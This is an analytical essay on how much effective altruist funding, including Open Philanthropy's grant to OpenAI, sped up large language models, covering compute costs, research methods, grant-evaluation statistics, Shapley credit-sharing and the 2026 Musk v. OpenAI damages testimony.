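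Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. GPT-3's training run, which Cottier estimates cost $12 million in 2020, would cost $3 million in 2024 and $750,000 in 2028. A developer who first had the idea in 2028 and had $12 million to spend could start with a run 16 times the size of GPT-3's.

The reader concluded that even if the movement had put AI ten years ahead, which was doubtful, that lead would have shrunk to less than four years by the time AI reached human level. A second reader guessed a speed-up of around five years. A third put the chance of a speed-up of more than ten years at about 3 per cent, reasoning that unless hardware stopped improving, somebody would have tried the same things within a decade.

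Some people thought the movement's benefits might outweigh the harm of such a speed-up. One participant would not have given up the whole history of LessWrong, including its work describing the alignment problem, to get five years back. The reader who made the hardware argument agreed that a world without the movement would have been less worried about safety, and found it hard to say that losing a few years had made things worse overall.

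Christiano had used similar reasoning to defend RLHF. He argued that if safety researchers held back useful techniques, companies would spend less on AI for a while, then scale up faster once they saw what they had missed. He thought this faster scaling would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. He also preferred a world in which companies were already spending $10 billion on a training run by the time AI could transform society, because there would be less room for a sudden jump.

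LLMs come near the start of the process, so catching up would shorten their delay much less than the delay to human-level AI. In the reader's imagined world, people might wait most of the ten years for a good chatbot and still get human-level AI less than four years late. A small estimated delay for human-level AI is therefore compatible with a large one for language models.

The same distinction came up in the discussion about Anthropic. One commenter argued that competition from Anthropic had made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early, which brought human-level AI forward by three to five months, and probably more once better AI began to speed up research. Another participant answered that an earlier release isn't the same as an earlier invention. OpenAI would have continued its research while it held ChatGPT back, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. It also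 wasn't clear how the effect could grow, since moving every later step forward by three months moves the last one forward by three months, not four.

### Computing power or ideas?

The reader who made the hardware argument allowed that it could fail if progress had needed a long series of ideas, each building on the one before. In that case, cheap hardware would not have let latecomers skip any of them.

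The commenter who estimated three to seven years for OpenAI described two extreme worlds. In the first, the price of computing alone determines when human-level AI arrives, so by building GPT-3 early OpenAI only gives people more warning. In the second, computing is plentiful and progress depends on ideas such as the transformer, RLHF and the decision to scale up GPT-2. By supplying some of these ideas early, OpenAI also makes human-level AI arrive sooner. The commenter thought reality was closer to the second world, and that few other organisations could have made the same bets. But another participant thought Google and others had been only about six months from releasing their own chatbots.

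Recent evidence gives some support to the importance of ideas. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing) had contributed most to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan co-led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Sam McCandlish, who also worked on that study and co-founded Anthropic, said the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That limit is about 330 times the number GPT-3 took.

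Both men work for Anthropic, which believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so they have some reason to stress methods. But McCandlish used the figures to argue for stricter regulation, with a lower threshold that could cover more of the company's models. Both also said that computing power remains very important, and a 330-fold increase would still be large.

If better methods have driven most of the recent progress, a missing lab or research team could have delayed AI by more than the hardware argument implies. How much more depends on the kind of methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given test result by a factor of 12.0,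 and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 as much computing as one in 2019 to get the same result.

So most of the gain measured in the experiment came from collecting and filtering text better. Many groups can do that in parallel without a rare insight, so the absence of one lab is unlikely to have delayed it by years. However, the largest models in the experiment were trained with only 10¹⁹ calculations, about a thirty-thousandth of the number used to train GPT-3, and some methods help much more at larger scales.

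*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design in which only part of the network processes each word might save a tenth of the computation in a small training run but make a very large one four times as efficient. A researcher who thought of it when only small runs were possible would see little benefit. Most of the gain from ideas like this depends on better hardware, so crediting all of it to the idea overstates the inventor's contribution.

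Researchers also need computers to find out which ideas are any good. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

Doubling labour raises the rate of progress by 46 per cent, and doubling computing raises it by 37 per cent. A lab that loses its funding loses both labour and computing, and neither is much use without the other.

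The model also offers a rough check on Greenblatt's own guess about OpenAI's staff. If their effect built up over OpenAI's first seven years, a six-month delay without them would require that they supplied about 12 per cent of the field's research labour and that nobody would have taken their place. A three-year delay would require 48 per cent. The movement never supplied close to half of the world's AI researchers. However, Greenblatt proposed the model for a different purpose, and it can't represent one person persuading a company to spend millions on a risky experiment.

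The years around 2020 are more informative than 2026 about the arrival of LLMs. Rich companies already knew the main methods and could afford the computing, but most of them didn't believe a much larger model would be worth the money. This suggests that ideas held back LLMs more than computing power did. But training a larger model also got cheaper every year, which limits how long the world could plausibly have gone without anyone trying it.

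## What evidence would settle the question?

No experiment could directly test whether LLMs would exist without effective altruist money, or check the estimates of the speed-up. Doctors test a drug by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others, but there has been only one OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy funded it. Other countries can't serve as the comparison, because researchers in China and South Korea read OpenAI's papers as soon as they came out.

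Researchers can test some narrower claims. EA funders have made hundreds of grants to individuals, so researchers can compare people who got money with people who didn't. They can also look at what happened when a big donor suddenly stopped giving, or read what people at OpenAI wrote while deciding how to spend their budget.

### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

People who win grants are usually more promising than people who don't, so they would tend to do better even if the money were useless. Economists get around this with a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a funder scores applications out of 100 and pays for those that get 70 or more. Applicants with 71 points are hardly any better than applicants with 69, so if they go on to publish much more, the money is the likely reason. Funders make exceptions, so crossing the line may only raise an applicant's chance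 of a grant. The calculation allows for that:

effect of a grant = jump in the outcome at the cut-off ÷ jump in the chance of a grant at the cut-off

If applicants just above the funding cutoff publish 0.6 more papers on average than those just below it, and are 60 percentage points more likely to hold a grant, then a grant adds 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 paper on average.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied every application for a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent, which implies that researchers would have published about 14 papers without it. The economists' explanation is that most rejected applicants probably found money elsewhere, but the result would look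 much the same if the researchers had not needed the money.

Jacob and Lefgren measured what happens when one researcher loses one grant while every funder keeps operating. Their result doesn't show that science would have carried on without the NIH, because if the NIH had closed, all its researchers would have been looking for other money at the same time.

Extra money can affect a whole field quite differently. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used the fact that each NIH institute funds applications strictly in order of score until its budget runs out. If funding near the cutoff were random, about half of a research area's applications there would succeed. When more than half did, the economists treated the extra money as a windfall. They linked grants to the papers they supported, and those papers to the patents that cited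 them. An extra $10 million for an area led companies to take out 2.7 more patents, even after allowing for research that public money might have displaced. Half of the patents were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so looking for the effects of safety grants only in safety research may miss many of them.

Early grants may also help people raise money without making them more productive. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British researchers who won early-career awards published no more than comparable unsuccessful applicants, but brought in significantly more research income afterwards.

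To run such a study on EA funders, researchers would need the Long-Term Future Fund's and Open Philanthropy's records of individual applicants, both accepted and rejected, with any scores grantmakers gave before deciding. Only applications from before 2020 could be relevant to GPT-3. For each applicant near the cut-off, the researchers would find out what other funding the person got over the next five years and whether that person went on to help build LLMs.

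If applicants just above the funding cut-off were clearly more likely to have helped build LLMs than those just below it, that would be good evidence that grants changed careers. If there were no such difference, the reason would matter. If rejected applicants had found jobs at Google, that would suggest that EA money was replaceable, but if another EA donor had funded them, we would learn nothing about the effect of the movement as a whole.

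There may not be enough applicants. Suppose 30 per cent of narrow winners and 20 per cent of narrow losers later helped build LLMs. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points

so chance could explain the whole 10-point gap. It would take about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The Long-Term Future Fund made 141 grants in the ten months to March 2024, by which time ChatGPT was already out.

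*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, which examined NIH fellowships for young scientists, warns that regression discontinuity doesn't fit many funding systems, because staff often have discretion over who gets an award instead of following a strict cut-off. Open Philanthropy had even more discretion over its grant to OpenAI, which it proposed itself, so there was no narrowly rejected applicant to compare OpenAI with. Smaller grants could have sped up LLMs only if the people they helped were hard to replace.

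### Did the collapse of FTX slow anything down?

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 looks at first like a natural experiment, because a large donor disappeared for reasons unrelated to AI. The team running its Future Fund resigned on 10 November. They wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

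*How FTX's collapse impacts AI* cites a *New York Times* report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic had received $500 million of that, leaving the others little more than $30 million, or under half a million dollars each on average. They may have received even less, as *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cautions that its own total for FTX's fund could be too high if many of the grants were never paid.

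LLM development did not falter after the resignations. OpenAI released ChatGPT 20 days later and GPT-4 the following March. But this is very poor evidence that EA money hadn't mattered. By the time of the resignations, OpenAI had already shown GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August, Anthropic had its $500 million, and the grant to OpenAI was five years old. Withdrawing money once LLM development was well under way can't show whether earlier money started it. ChatGPT also drew so much new money into AI that nobody could have noticed the effect of losing a few million dollars.

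The collapse could still help to show how replaceable safety grants were. Some groups had received their money by November 2022 and others were still waiting. Suppose the groups that had been waiting grew from 10 staff to 11 over the next year, while those with their money in hand grew from 10 to 14. The loss then cost each waiting group

(14 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 3 staff

even though it grew. Economists call this comparison difference in differences. It works only if the two sets of groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and here there is a complication. Some groups feared that the bankruptcy court would make them return what they had received, so they may have stopped hiring too.

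### What can labs without EA money show?

DeepSeek has built some of the best-known Chinese models with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund. Its models, and those of Baidu, Huawei and others, show that a company can build an LLM without effective altruist donors.

DeepSeek started in 2023, three years after GPT-3, so its engineers already knew that very large models worked and how to tune them, partly with methods that OpenAI's safety researchers had helped develop. Its success shows that EA money was unnecessary once others had worked out how to build these models, but not who would have worked that out without EA money, or when.

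A better comparison than DeepSeek would be a company that took no EA money, knew nothing of OpenAI's language models and was working towards similar models anyway. Baidu comes closest. It published a scaling law in 2017 and made slow progress afterwards, but it was only one of several companies that could have built a very large model. An internal Google plan for a very large model, written before GPT-3 came out, would be more informative than many more labs like DeepSeek.

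### What would documents have to show?

Historians and political scientists often have to explain events that happened only once, such as a war. One method is process tracing, in which they work out what records should exist if an explanation is right, then look for them. A true claim must pass a hoop test, so failing one nearly rules the claim out, but passing gives it little support. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves the claim, but failing means little because the evidence would be rare even if the claim were true.

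The claim that the 2017 grant made OpenAI's language models arrive at least a year sooner passes a hoop test only if OpenAI would have been short of cash without the grant. Its accounts show that it would have been, since it began 2018 with less than three months' spending in the bank. A smoking gun would be a 2018 or 2019 memo in which OpenAI's managers approved a language-model training run because an instalment of the grant had arrived. No such memo has been found.

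Bayes' rule shows how much each finding should change our minds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose the claim starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. That figure and the other percentages in the first two columns are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | If the claim is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after searching and not finding it |
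|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts showing a cash shortage without the grant | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| Memo tying a training run to the grant | 20% | 0.5% | 82% | 8% |

Finding the shortage raises our belief only to 17 per cent, because a young non-profit might well be short of cash whether or not the grant sped up its language work. Not finding the memo should hardly change our belief, particularly since most of the files that might contain it are closed.

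Even complete accounts would leave some uncertainty about what a particular donor's money paid for. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant and expert for OpenAI, traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on its charitable mission, Local News Matters reported. AIChief reported that the money went to expenses such as salaries and computing, and that the cross-examination turned to how to trace donations that OpenAI had mixed together.

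The same difficulty would arise with Open Philanthropy's money. Suppose OpenAI receives $10 million from Musk, then $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and spends $8 million on cloud computing. An accountant who assumes the oldest money is spent first will conclude that Musk paid the whole bill, while one who divides it in proportion will assign $4 million to each donor. Neither method shows what OpenAI would have cut if it had received only $10 million.

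Draft budgets could show whether large language models would exist without effective altruist money. Musk's lawsuit made public some of OpenAI's emails and Greg Brockman's journal, but the most useful records are still wholly or partly private.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's draft budgets and board minutes, 2017 to 2019 | what it would have cut without the grant |
| OpenAI's talks with other donors and investors, 2016 to 2019 | who would have replaced the money, and how soon |
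| Open Philanthropy's internal messages about the grant and the board seat | whether OpenAI acted differently because of either |
| Google's, DeepMind's and Microsoft's plans for language models before May 2020 | how close they were to building something like GPT-3 |
| Offers and refusals in Anthropic's first funding round | whether other investors would have paid |
| EA funders' rejected applications, with scores | whether grants changed people's careers |

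The plans of OpenAI's rivals matter most for the broadest claim, that LLMs would not exist without effective altruist money. If Google had already approved a model of GPT-3's size by early 2020, then LLMs would exist today even if OpenAI had closed in 2018, and the grant's effect on OpenAI's budget would not matter for this claim. If Google's managers had considered such a model and turned it down, OpenAI's survival would look much more important.

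### Following the citations

Researchers could also adapt Azoulay and colleagues' method and trace grants through published work. They would collect papers that thank an EA funder, then check whether the papers describing GPT-3, InstructGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and other important models cite them. A citation may be only a courtesy, so someone would have to read each one and judge whether the developers had used the cited method. If they had, researchers would then check whether another group had published something similar at about the same time.

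A useful method from before 2020 that only EA-funded researchers had developed would be strong evidence that grants affected the technology. The likeliest candidates, the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and the later theory of scaling laws, don't show a direct link to EA funding, but a full search might turn up others.

A search that found nothing would be less conclusive. Papers by OpenAI's staff don't normally thank OpenAI's donors, so the search would miss the $30 million grant. It would also miss conversations, training and career advice. Companies also now publish much less about how they build their models.

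### How should donors share the credit?

Even with every record open, people could agree about what would have happened without EA money and still disagree about how much credit or blame its donors deserve. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit in 1953. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, in a random order. Each gets credit for whatever changes on his or her arrival, averaged over all possible orders. For *n* contributors, the share of contributor *i* is

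φ*i* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *S* runs over every group that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of people in the group, and *v*(*S*) is what the group achieves by itself.

Suppose again that Ada, Bruno and Clara would each pay the whole cost of opening a lab. Whoever arrives first opens it, and the other two change nothing. Ada comes first in two of the six possible orders, so her share is one third, as are Bruno's and Clara's. Yet each has a but-for effect of zero, because either of the others would have opened the lab.

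Now suppose the lab needs all three donors. If any one of them refused, it would stay shut, so each has a but-for effect equal to the whole lab. Shapley's rule now credits the donor who arrives last, and each donor is last in two of the six possible orders, so each again gets a third of the credit. The rule can therefore give the same credit to a donor who made no difference as to one the lab could not do without.

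The donations to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020 show how sensitive the two measures can be. Musk gave about $38 million, Open Philanthropy $30 million, Newell $20 million and everyone else about $45 million. For simplicity, we can treat everyone else as one donor and suppose OpenAI needed a certain total to survive.

| Total OpenAI needed | Would it have survived without Open Philanthropy? | Open Philanthropy's Shapley share |
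|---|---|---|
| $100 million | yes | 1/12 |
| $110 million | no | 1/3 |

If OpenAI needed $100 million, it could have lost either Open Philanthropy or Newell, but not both. If it needed $110 million, it could have lost Newell but not Open Philanthropy. Raising the requirement by a tenth therefore makes Open Philanthropy indispensable and increases its share of the credit from a twelfth to a third. These thresholds are invented, and real donors might have given more if another had dropped out.

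Ngo's view of responsibility is closer to Shapley's rule, under which two groups share the blame equally if either could have caused the harm alone.

### How much of OpenAI did Musk's donations create?

A calculation of this kind came before a court in 2026. Musk's expert witness, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, tried to estimate how much of the wealth OpenAI and Microsoft had gained came from Musk's $38 million and his other help. His highest figure was $134 billion. Part of that was Microsoft's alleged gain, as the breakdown in the Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* shows, though news reports often describe the whole figure as a share of OpenAI's value.

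| Source of the gains | Low estimate, $ billion | High estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit | 65.5 | 109.4 |
| Microsoft | 13.3 | 25.1 |
| Total | 78.8 | 134.5 |

Wazzan attributed 50 to 75 per cent of the non-profit's value to Musk. The non-profit owns a little more than a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit business, and the published figures imply that he valued the non-profit at between $131 billion and $146 billion. For Microsoft, he took 26.2 per cent of the value of its stake in OpenAI, the same percentage as the non-profit's stake, and again credited a share of that to Musk.

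Wazzan based the 50 to 75 per cent on four factors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026): Musk's share of the donations before he left in 2018, the stake he would have had under a 2017 proposal for a for-profit company, his current stake in his AI company, xAI, and his non-financial help, such as recruiting.

In *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft objected to nearly every step of Wazzan's calculation. They said he had looked at Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest. The 2017 proposal assumed that Musk would invest another $100 million, which he never did. Wazzan also gave no weights for the four factors, so nobody could repeat the calculation. The lawyers also argued that he counted some of the gains twice by adding part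 of Microsoft's stake to the non-profit's.

The defendants had billions of dollars at stake, but their most damaging points came from Wazzan's own testimony. He had not calculated a share for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the staff. "The other guys would reside in the piece that's left over," he said. He credited Musk with helping recruit the researcher Durk Kingma, then admitted he didn't know who Kingma was.

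Leaving out the other contributors is a serious flaw in any division of credit, because the shares have to add up to 100 per cent. If Open Philanthropy's $30 million were credited at the same rate per dollar as Musk's $38 million, its share would be 39 to 59 per cent. At the top of the range, the two donors together would account for well over 100 per cent of the non-profit's value, leaving nothing for the people who built the models. Wazzan could answer that Musk's money came earlier and that Musk gave more than money, but he would then need to show how much each was worth, which he hadn't done.

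The lawyers also complained that Wazzan had ignored causation. He had assumed that OpenAI and Microsoft were liable, and treated all their gains from the for-profit company as the result of the alleged wrong. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, allowed this because expert witnesses on damages may assume that other evidence will establish causation, and she left the trial to test how convincing his estimate was. Capacity's *$134bn OpenAI lawsuit backfires* (2026) reported that at a hearing on 13 March she had suggested he was pulling "numbers out of the air" and said she didn't find his evidence particularly persuasive. But PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge* reported her saying that without him "this trial is done, because they have no evidence of damages".

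The trial never properly tested the estimate. On 18 May, Wazzan began testifying about damages while the jury considered whether OpenAI was liable. A clerk interrupted him after an hour because the jury had reached a verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The nine jurors had taken less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported that finding (quoted in Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

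Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, or whether Musk deserved credit for half of its non-profit's value, three-quarters or almost none. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. Even a ruling that accepted Wazzan's percentages would have determined only how much of the gains OpenAI and Microsoft should give up, not what would have happened to OpenAI without Musk's $38 million.
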